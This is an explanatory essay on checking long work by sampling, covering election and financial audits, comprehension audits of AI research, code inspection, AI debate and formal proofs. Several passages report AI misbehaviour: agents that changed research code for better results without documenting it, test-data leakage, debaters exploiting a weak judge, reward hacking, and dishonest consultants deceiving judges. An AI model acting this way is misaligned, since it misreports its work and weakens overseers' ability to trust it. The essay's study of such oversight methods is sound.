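variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of pages by it gives the number of independent pages that would be equally informative. With 30 consecutive pages and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the excerpt is as informative as about 4.4 independent pages.

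| How the official spends her 30 pages | Design effect | Equivalent independent pages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 separate pages | 1.0 | 30 |
| 10 runs of 3 pages | 1.4 | 21.4 |
| 3 runs of 10 pages | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| 1 run of 30 pages | 6.8 | 4.4 |

If individual pages differ in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, 30 separately chosen pages give the report's average to within about 0.7 points at 95% confidence, and a single run of 30 gives it to within about 1.9. Under this model a longer run would barely help, because a run of any length is worth at most 1/ρ, or five, independent pages. Real pages probably resemble each other less the further apart they are, in which case a long excerpt does somewhat better than this. The calculation also assumes that the run starts at a random place. The opening pages may differ systematically from the rest, and the design effect does not account for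 that.

Runs are even worse at detecting clustered flaws. A sample of 30 separate random pages has a 66% chance of including at least one of ten flawed pages, whether those ten are scattered or all in one chapter. But if the ten are consecutive and well away from either end of the report, a single run of 30 pages with a random start has only a 14% chance of including any of them.

California election law requires each county to hand-count the votes in 1% of its precincts. Lindeman and Stark (2012) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that 100 ballots drawn individually can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

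Unlike a ballot, though, page 187 of a report may not make sense by itself. A reader who hasn't read the preceding pages may miss a flaw or imagine one. Ten runs of three pages would be a fair compromise, since they give her some context and keep about 70% of the information.

### Sampling until the evidence suffices

An auditor who finds one error in a planned sample of 60 items raises her risk of accepting a bad account if she checks more items in the hope of diluting the error. If she had planned to check 93 items from the start, she could have allowed one error and kept her risk at 5%. But suppose she accepts the account when the first 60 items are clean, and when they contain one error, extends the sample to 93 and accepts if she finds no more. A bad account then has two chances to pass, and her risk of accepting one with a 5% error rate is 7.3%. Each further extension raises the risk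 again.

Election auditors can keep sampling ballots without losing control of the risk of error. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that they will stop early when the announced result is wrong. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) traces the method to work by the statistician Philip Stark in 2008.

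Lindeman and Stark give a version that can be done by hand. Suppose a candidate won 60% of the vote in the machine count. The auditors subtract a small margin, say one point, which leaves 59%. They start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 for each valid ballot for the winner and by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 for each valid ballot for anyone else. They stop and confirm the result when the score passes 9.9, and they go to a full count if it falls below 0.011. If the first fourteen ballots were all for the winner, the score would reach 10.15 and the audit would end.

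The procedure works because, if the election was a tie, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.18 or 0.82, which average to 1. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, and if the announced winner lost, the odds are worse. The 10% limit applies however many times the auditors look at the score, so they may check it after every ballot.

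The number of ballots auditors need to examine depends on how close the election was and hardly at all on its size. With a risk limit of 10%, they should expect to examine about 120 ballots if the winner really has 60% of the vote, 480 if the winner has 55%, and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. Lindeman and Stark estimate that about 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where voters cast 13.7 million ballots.

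Comparing each sampled paper ballot with the machine's record of it takes fewer ballots in close races. In 2011, a mayoral race in Merced County, California, had a margin of under 200 votes. Four people each supplied two digits to start a random-number generator, which the auditors used to draw 198 of the 7,120 ballots. All 198 matched the electronic record, so the auditors confirmed the result.

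The official could adapt the gambler's score to her report. Suppose she would reject a report with flaws on 10% of its pages and expects a good one to have them on 2%. She starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.98/0.90 for each clean page and by 0.02/0.10 for each flawed one, stopping when the score reaches 20 for a 5% risk. Treating the draws as independent, she needs 36 clean pages to accept the report, compared with 29 if she had fixed the number in advance. In exchange for the seven extra pages, she can keep sampling after finding a flaw. If she finds one flawed page, she can still accept after 56 pages in total, and if the flaws keep coming she will end up reading the whole report. She can also stop sampling at any point and read every page. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) explains that switching to a full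 count can never increase the risk.

A similar idea has since come back to financial auditing. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, designed a procedure in which the auditor draws transactions, with larger ones more likely to come up, until she has estimated the misstated share of the money precisely enough. They point out what absolute certainty would cost instead. She would have to check transactions from the largest down until the unchecked ones made up less than the error she could tolerate. For a report whose 300 pages all matter equally and a tolerance of 5%, that means reading about 285 of them. (The procedure can also use an AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong, and its guarantee survives if the guesses are bad.)

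A risk limit is the chance of missing a mistake if there is one. Lindeman and Stark warn that a 10% risk limit does not mean a 10% chance that the final result is wrong. The same distinction applies to the official's reports. Suppose 90% of the reports she receives have flaws on 5% of their pages and the rest have none. A bad report passes a check of 60 random pages only 4.6% of the time, but because bad reports are so common, 29% of the reports that pass are bad. If only half of the reports she receives were bad, about 4% of those that pass would be bad.

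Election audits also rely on a trustworthy paper record. Lindeman and Stark write that an audit "might be mere theater" without evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. If the record is sound and the rules for interpreting it are clear, a full hand count settles who won. Reading a whole report is a less certain fallback, because careful readers can miss things and disagree.

### Auditing whether researchers understand their AI's work

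In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues published a proposal for comprehension audits, which apply sampling to the research output of AI companies. The auditors sample *contributions*, meaningful pieces of work such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors question the people responsible about the whole contribution, so they have a chance to notice an incoherent design, which someone reading random pages of code would probably miss.

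The auditors first learn how the company works and follow its projects. After picking a contribution, they study its code, experiments and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting of, for example, 90 minutes, at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. Together, the attendees must be able to explain in depth the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for their decisions. They must also know the results well, but they do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field knows.

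The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. A failure stops any release that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem, and after repeated failures the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Desired chance of finding one | Audits needed if 25% of contributions would fail | If 10% would fail | If 5% would fail |
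|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 45 |
| 99% | 17 | 44 | 90 |

These numbers come from the simple detection formula. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits all miss them is 0.75¹⁷, or 0.8%. So as few as 17 audits per quarter would very likely reveal that a company has broadly lost track of its own research, which is the main threat the proposal addresses. If only 5% of contributions would fail, the same 17 audits would find at least one failure only 58% of the time.

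A single failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 25%, so the auditors would have to investigate further before drawing conclusions about the company. Bodkin and colleagues intend a failure to trigger closer scrutiny.

The figures in the table depend on the auditors choosing contributions at random and on failures being independent. The failures would not be independent if the auditors saved time by examining several contributions from each of a few teams. In the extreme case, a quarter of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. Seventeen audits spread over only four random teams would then find a failure 68% of the time instead of 99%.

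The proposal lets auditors pick work at random, but also because it is important or because the records suggest that no human looked at it closely. They may cancel an audit during preparation if the team clearly understands its work, unless they picked the contribution at random, since dropping the ones that look fine would bias the sample.

No AI company has yet tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a 10% failure rate. The pilot would take two auditors about three months and roughly 1,000 hours between them, plus 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the auditors' training. At the same pace, the 90 audits needed to find a 5% failure rate with 99% probability would take the auditors about 4,100 hours. For rates that low, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors choose what to audit more by warning signs than at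 random. Auditors would find failures sooner if the warning signs were good, but the percentages in the table would no longer apply.

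## The case for reading the whole

The official can use a random sample to estimate how many pages of her 300-page report are flawed. People who think she should read the whole report object that this estimate leaves out much of what she needs to know. One bad page can do more harm than fifty clumsy ones. Some flaws appear only when a reader compares two distant pages, and some qualities belong to the report as a whole.

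### Harm and length

A few lines can matter more than whole chapters, so carefully reading a tenth of a document's pages may not remove a tenth of the risk. Deloitte's 237-page review of Australian welfare compliance included a made-up court quotation two sentences long. Chris Rudge, the researcher who exposed the review, found up to 20 errors in it. According to Newsday (2025), he considered the quotation more serious than the invented academic references because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

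The official has already spent an hour on 30 pages, and the other 270 would take nine more. Reading them is worthwhile when

q × k × H > c

where q is the probability that the unread pages contain a serious flaw, k is her catch rate, H is the harm of accepting the flawed report and c is the cost of the reading. If nine hours of her time cost A$900, q is 3% and k is 70%, she should read on whenever the harm would exceed about A$43,000. The Deloitte review cost A$440,000, so for a document of that importance a full reading is cheap. For a thousand routine memos it probably isn't.

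She could instead read the most important pages in full and sample the rest, as auditors do. But before reading, she may not know that a recommendation depends on two sentences in a legal summary.

### Why random pages rarely expose a contradiction

Suppose again that a pilot programme has 12,000 people on page 40 and 21,000 on page 260. A random sample of 30 of the 300 pages has a 30/300 chance of including page 40. If it does, the sample has 29 of the other 299 pages, so the chance that it also includes page 260 is 29/299. The chance of including both is therefore about 1%, compared with 10% for a flaw on a single page.

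A reader who samples a fraction f of a long document will see a given page with probability about f, and both of two given pages with probability about f². If finding a flaw requires comparing three pages, the probability of seeing all three is about f³.

| Random pages read, out of 300 | Chance of including one given page | Chance of including both of two given pages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1% |
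| 60 | 20% | 4% |
| 150 | 50% | 25% |
| 213 | 71% | 50% |
| 293 | 98% | 95% |

The official is only a little more likely to catch a contradiction if the report contains several. If there are ten, with each half on a different page, 30 random pages have a 9% chance of including both halves of at least one. If ten pages each had a local flaw instead, she would have a 66% chance of seeing at least one. Spreading the sample across the report can improve her estimate of average quality by reducing the design effect, but it does not solve this problem.

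She can improve her chances by searching the report for every other mention of each figure she reads. Thirty random pages have a 19% chance of including at least one of pages 40 and 260, and searching for the figure on either page can lead her to the other. Even if the searching leaves her time for only 15 pages, her chance is still about 10%, ten times what it is if she reads 30 pages without searching. Searching works well for numbers and names, but it helps much less with two recommendations that rest on incompatible assumptions, because the two passages may have no words in common.

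### Qualities that belong to the whole

A literary agent who likes a novel's opening may still reject the complete book because the plot fails. Arguments can fail in a similar way. Suppose the report's main recommendation depends on 20 steps, and the official judges each step 98% likely to be sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is only 67%, so she could approve of every page and still have good reason to doubt the recommendation.

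Omissions are also hard to judge from reading only part of a document. The official can search the report for answers to the questions in her department's brief, but she needs to know everything the report covers to notice that it omits something the brief didn't mention, such as a cheaper policy. An accurate summary might be enough if someone has checked it against the report.

### Whole documents in machine translation

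The clearest experiment on the value of reading the whole comes from translation. In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They based this on ratings from bilingual crowd workers, who scored one sentence at a time.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators the same human and machine translations both as isolated sentences and as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. For each item, the translators picked the better version or declared a tie. Four saw the Chinese original and judged accuracy, and four others saw only the English and judged fluency. To catch careless raters, the researchers scrambled the words of some translations.

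| Judgment, ignoring ties | Single sentences: preferred the human | Whole articles: preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Fluency | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The translators found no significant difference in accuracy between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. The 13-point shift in accuracy is about 2.5 standard errors if every judgment counts as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance. The shift in fluency is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The translators also agreed only weakly with one another, scoring between 0.13 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

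One six-sentence article shows what the sentence raters missed. It was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A bilingual reader could reject "Twitter" immediately, but might accept either of the other names in a sentence read by itself.

The system translated each sentence separately, so inconsistent names were expected. Current language models can translate with the surrounding text in view, so the size of the effect in 2018 is a poor guide to their work. The experiment still shows that two translations can look equally accurate when read in pieces, even when readers of the whole prefer one.

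The Conference on Machine Translation began collecting ratings of whole documents for its large annual evaluation in 2019. That year, raters saw one segment (usually a sentence) at a time before scoring the document. In 2020, most raters of translations out of English had the entire document on screen. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared the two years. Rating 200 segments took 111 minutes with the full document on screen, up from 66. Raters agreed somewhat more about document scores but less about the average of the segment scores. The texts differed between the years, so the layout may not explain all of these changes.

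In the 2020 data, the same person scored each document and its segments with the whole document in view. The document's score correlated 0.92 with the average score of its segments, which seems to weaken the case for reading the whole, but the segment scores may already have reflected the context. The average also included every segment, and the correlation was 0.86 when only the first five were used.

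The worst segment's score (0.74) predicted the document score less well than the average segment score did. If one bad sentence usually ruined a news translation, the worst segment's score should have been a better predictor. The argument from concentrated harm is therefore stronger for legal advice or software than for news translations.

Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed a compromise in which raters read a continuous snippet of every document, with longer snippets from longer documents. They tested whether a sample ranked translation systems in the same order as the full set of texts. On one automatic measure, samples of whole documents changed the order in 34 of 43 translation directions in the median run, compared with 18 for snippets. The snippets' advantage may have come partly from judging every system on the same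 snippets, since the whole-document samples differed between systems. The automatic measures also ignored context, so the test could not show what raters lose by reading snippets.

### Inspecting every line of code

Software engineers have had a formal procedure for reading everything since the 1970s. Michael Fagan of IBM described it in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A small team, typically a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, hears an overview, and then each member studies the material alone. At the inspection meeting, one member paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. The team records the errors but leaves the programmer to correct them later, and the moderator checks the corrections.

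The mix of people helps catch faults that involve several parts of a program. Suppose one file stores a time limit in seconds and another reads it as milliseconds. Each file looks correct on its own, but the designer may remember which unit the rest of the system expects. Software engineers call this a *delocalized defect*, the programming equivalent of a relational flaw.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) studied such defects in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. They gave 50 people, mostly professional developers, one small and two larger code changes with planted defects. Reviewers with a greater working memory capacity, meaning that they could hold more in mind at once, tended to find more of the delocalized defects. The association was moderate, and for other defects it almost disappeared. A reviewer who opens every file thus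 has the chance to see a delocalized defect but may have forgotten the first half by the time she reaches the second. (Reviewers also miss more when they read too fast.)

The two halves of an inconsistency may be in different documents, so someone could read a whole paper without learning that its code does something different. *Beyond the Text* (2026) reports at least one consistency problem in 28 of 96 code repositories that AI agents produced for research papers. The most common kind was a substantial discrepancy in the implementation (ten cases), often because the agent had changed the code to get better results and not documented the change faithfully. Another seven cases involved *leakage*, in which a model gets access to test data or answers that it should not have.

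### Where faults fall in long model outputs

Some AI systems make more mistakes later in the texts they write. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models write long summaries of documents. They split the summaries into facts and used another model to score how well the source supported each one, from 0 to 1. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised the longest sources, the average scores for successive fifths of the summary were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61.

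Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline, so the pattern is not universal even among small models. It also doesn't seem inherent in summarising, because support for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered by the end. When Llama summarised the source in chunks and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from about 10 points to 2.

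*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) found a related drift in AI-written books. Using 360 prompts, it compared each chapter with the system's own plan for that chapter. The match gradually worsened in later chapters, to a level the study considered too low for reliable book-length writing. The system planned Chapter 1 directly from the plan for the whole book and wrote it before planning the others, so the opening was more closely tied to the book's plan than later chapters were.

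Both results are a problem for anyone who judges AI output by its first few pages. They are less of a problem for random sampling, which covers the end as often as the beginning. A reader who has the source can check an unsupported claim without reading the rest of the summary.

Contradictions are harder to sample because the reader has to see both halves. In the AI-written stories that Li and colleagues examined, the original fact typically appeared 20% to 24% of the way through and the contradiction at 34% to 49%, excluding slips in narrative perspective. In a 300-page report, the fact would fall around pages 60 to 70 and the contradiction around pages 100 to 150. Someone reading from page 1 would have seen both by about the midpoint, which is far more reading than a 30-page excerpt but less than the whole report. These positions describe only the contradictions that the checking model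 found, and reports may differ from stories.

The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length. Li and colleagues also found that errors of style and perspective, which a reader can often see within a page or two, had almost no correlation with errors in facts, timelines, characters or settings. Smooth, consistent prose was therefore little evidence that a story's facts agreed with one another.

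Research reports show a similar mix. *ReportLogic* (2026) examined AI-written reports that often lost in comparisons with other reports. Some gave figures that were reasonable individually but conflicted across sections. Others jumped between topics or left out the reasoning behind important conclusions. *ReportLogic* considered these failures more damaging than poor fluency.

Many other faults in research reports are local. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in the output of AI-Q, a system in which a coordinating agent directs several AI agents that gather information. About 85% of the errors in the final reports arose at the coordinating agent. Roughly 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as missing or inadequate citations. A reader could find most of these by checking individual passages against their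 sources.

| Fault | What a reader needs to see it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim in a summary | One page and the original document | Yang and colleagues |
| Missing or inadequate citation | One page and the cited sources | Hirsch and colleagues |
| Slip in narrative perspective | Usually one page or its neighbours | Li and colleagues |
| Abrupt jump between sections | The pages on either side of the break | *ReportLogic* |
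| Conflicting figures | Two pages, possibly far apart | *ReportLogic* |
| Conflicting dates or places | Two pages, often far apart | Li and colleagues |
| Chapter that departs from its plan | The chapter and the plan | *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* |
| Code that differs from the paper | The paper and the code | *Beyond the Text* |

### Would a sample have caught the Deloitte references?

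The Deloitte review is a weaker case for reading the whole report than it might seem, because its invented references are local flaws and there were many of them. Information Age's *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors* counts 12 references to one nonexistent work and two to another.

After publication, government staff went through the report's footnotes one by one. Their table, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has released, has 140 entries and marks 46 of them "Review required". Many of the 46 had minor problems, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author. For 21, the staff could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist. (A few of those 21 were real works with the wrong title or case number.)

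Suppose the department had drawn ten of the 140 entries at random before accepting the report and tried to find each source. It would have had an 81% chance of drawing at least one of the 21, or a 97% chance with 20 entries. At five minutes each, checking ten would have taken less than an hour. Under the auditing standards for sampling, the department could not have dismissed a fake reference as a one-off without further work, so finding even one would have justified checking the rest.

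An official who read all 237 pages without looking up the sources could easily have done worse than one who properly checked a small sample of them. On 1 July 2025, three days before the date of the final report, someone at the department sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine were broken links, in footnotes from 1 to 138. No invented works were on the list, and none of the 21 untraceable entries had a link to click. The sender called these "initial formatting issues", so the department may have made other checks. Still, testing every link in the report would have found none of the 21, whereas a proper search for ten random sources would probably have found at least one.

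Sampling would have been less likely to catch the fabricated quotation. Only one of the 140 entries cited the court case, so a random sample of ten entries would have had a 7% chance of including it, and a sample of 20 a 14% chance. Even in the check of every footnote, staff recorded only that they could not find the report of the case, although the case existed. A journalist pointed out that the judge's order did not contain the quotation and that the case number belonged to an unrelated migration dispute.

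Deloitte attributed the errors partly to generative AI. According to a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the firm had used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. A year later, the Western Australian government sought a refund for another AI-aided Deloitte report over fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

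A small random check would probably have been enough to send the Australian review back, but it would not have settled whether Deloitte was right that the findings and recommendations still stood. To decide that, someone would have to trace each recommendation through the report and see how much of its support came from the invented sources and the misquoted judgment.

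## The case for making long work checkable in parts

Tracing Deloitte's recommendations back to their sources would be slow, and some people blame the report's form. They want producers to deliver long work in a form that lets a reader tell from a short inspection whether it is sound. Computer scientists have proved that this is possible for formal proofs.

### Proofs that spread their errors

The theoretical model is the *probabilistically checkable proof*, a proof written with redundancy so that a few random lookups expose an error anywhere in it. Suppose a proof consists of 300 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 299 or less (a curve built from powers of x) passes through all of them in order. The writer replaces the 300 numbers with the curve's height at 30,000 points. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than 299 points, so changing one of the original numbers changes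 at least 29,701 of the 30,000 values, or 99% of them.

The checker has no correct copy to compare these values with, so the writer also turns the rules of the proof into an equation between curves. The two sides are the same curve if every step obeys the rules, but they disagree at almost every point if even one step breaks a rule. A checker who picks a point at random will then very probably see the disagreement. A few more lookups confirm that the values come from a curve.

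In 1992 computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker can test it by reading a few randomly chosen symbols, and that the number of symbols does not grow with the length of the proof. A correct proof always passes. Each round of checks has at least a one-in-two chance of exposing an incorrect proof, so twenty rounds would miss it less than once in a million times. By contrast, an official who reads 30 random pages of a 300-page report with one bad page has a 10% chance of finding that page.

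Ordinary writing has almost none of this redundancy. If the author of her report changes 12,000 to 21,000 on page 40, the other 299 pages stay exactly as they were. Likewise, a programmer can put the wrong unit of time in one file without altering a character of any other. (Bookkeepers get a little of the benefit by recording every transaction twice, so that a slip in one entry throws the totals out of balance.)

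Rewriting the report would not help either, because the method starts from a formal proof, in which every step follows an explicit rule. Nobody has written such rules for deciding whether evidence supports a welfare policy. The method also checks only the steps, so a valid argument based on a false assumption about the pilot programme would pass.

### Debate down to one passage

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, which aims for a similar effect with claims in ordinary language and relies on a second AI system to find the error.

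Suppose the system that wrote the official's report claims that the main recommendation would save money, and a second system earns a reward if it convinces her that it would not. The first system divides its case into ten claims that together imply the conclusion, such as the number of people affected and the saving per person. The second system picks one claim to dispute. The first system then divides that claim into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats until the dispute concerns something the official can check for herself, such as whether the figure on page 40 is 12,000 or 21,000. Three rounds lead from the conclusion to one of a thousand basic claims. The first system wins if that claim is true; otherwise the second wins. At any stage, the second system may also object that the ten claims do not imply the one above them.

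If the conclusion is false and each division is valid, at least one of the ten claims at every level must be false, and a capable opponent will choose a false one. The official therefore learns something about all thousand claims by checking one. If she picked one of the thousand at random, she would learn almost nothing about the others.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the main theoretical result, which is that debate with optimal play lets a judge with limited time settle any question in the class PSPACE. This class includes problems far too long for the judge to work through alone, such as determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, however large the board.

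Real debaters do not play optimally. A system may have good reason to think that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which of the thousand claims contains the error, and a dishonest opponent could deliberately write an *obfuscated argument*, the term researchers use for an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 variant of debate that aims to reduce the problem.

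The judge may also get the final check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines the simpler case of a person questioning one AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates were 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 30% of the time and five independent rounds at most about 0.2% of the time.

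### Experiments on stories the judge could not read

The best-known experiments on debate use QuALITY, a set of hard comprehension questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but could not read the story. Two debaters who had read it each argued for a different answer and could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge decided when to end the debate.

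For comparison, other judges questioned a single *consultant*, who had also read the story and argued for an answer that was right half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

On average, the judge of a debate saw 3.5% of the story, the equivalent of about ten pages of the official's report. Judges did well on so little text because two people with opposite interests had chosen it. Consultants revealed more, 5.8% of the story, but dishonest ones still deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

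In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. Without help, human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly and AI judges 48%.

| Judges | Debaters and consultants | Accuracy with a consultant | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
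| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for persuasiveness. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debate result is encouraging if AI systems become more persuasive. But it depended on verified quotations, since a dishonest debater who could invent passages might have told a different story.

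The judges in both experiments read the whole transcript, so neither experiment tested the part of the original idea that would save the judge the most work, which is checking only the last disputed claim. The judges also started with a specific question and two answers, whereas the official would need a debater to discover that there is a question to ask about pages 40 and 260.

The results are weaker when the debaters have no text that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such debates did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and a 2026 study in which they helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

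Carro and colleagues tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. The gain from debate is substantial, but 57.6% is still poor when a coin toss gives 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

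Other recent studies, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), use debate to produce a training signal. That paper cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, although success in all four declined as the supervised system became stronger. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 experiment found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Another found that, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, debate training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task as intended.

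### When the AI is usually right

In most of these experiments, the judge had no reason to favour either side at the start. But the official probably knows that her AI system is right most of the time, and she has already seen its answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position and found that the structured help they tested gave no overall advantage.

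In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an older OpenAI model that got three of the four right when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a sort of one-round debate.

People got 55% right by themselves and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but reading the arguments did not lead to a significantly larger improvement. According to an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help when the model was wrong. They also made people less inclined to follow the model in general.

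Those two effects work against each other, and the balance depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the arguments lead the official to overturn 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, her accuracy is 81%, better than the 75% she would get by copying its answers. If it is right 99% of the time, her accuracy is 94%, worse than the 99% she would get by copying. She may still prefer the arguments, because overturning a right answer might take her an hour of further checking, while accepting a wrong one could leave her department paying for a failed policy. A study that reports only overall accuracy gives the two mistakes equal weight.

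In the second study, people checked long AI answers by searching online, and half also received structured research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' more optimistic 2022 results. On the factual questions, people with an AI assistant did worse when they talked to it for more than one turn. People in the earlier study may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as models get better at answering the questions their users can already answer.

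### Summaries in layers

Layered summaries make a long report checkable without an opponent. Suppose the author divides the official's report into 30 sections of ten pages, summarises each on one page, and then condenses those 30 pages to three. If a statement in the three-page summary looks doubtful, the official can find the section summary it came from and then the section itself. She reads 14 pages in total, which takes her 28 minutes.

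Wu and colleagues used the same structure in their 2021 OpenAI study on summarising novels. At each layer, people judged a summary against the text the model had just summarised. Above the bottom layer, that text was itself a set of summaries, so a rater could not have noticed when a summary faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower layer.

Errors can accumulate quickly from one layer of summary to the next. If 95% of the facts are carried over correctly at each layer, about 90% remain correct after two layers and 86% after three. Omissions are harder to repair. Someone summarising page 40 may leave the size of a pilot programme out of the section summary because it looks like a minor detail, and no later layer can restore it. In the OpenAI study, people who had read the books rated only about 5% of the final summaries as matching the quality of human-written ones.

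Layers do help a little with finding contradictions. If 12,000 and 21,000 each have a 30% chance of appearing in their section summaries, there is a 9% chance that both appear in the 30 pages of summaries, which the official can read in an hour. Her chance of seeing both was about 1% with 30 random pages of the report.

### Proofs that software checks

Mathematicians have gone furthest in separating what people must read from what they can skip. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step. The kernel reads the entire proof, unlike the checker of a probabilistically checkable proof, but this takes computer time instead of human time. A person only has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

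When a theorem is short, checkers have far less to read. The three main theorems of *Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026) occupy fewer than 80 lines of Lean, which its authors checked by hand, while the complete proof runs to about 28,000 lines. They therefore had to read about 0.3% of the work, or less than one page of the official's report.

The largest test so far came in October 2026, when the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. A *group* is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*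 (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. A person reading one 50-line page every two minutes would need about 14 years of full-time work just to read the code.

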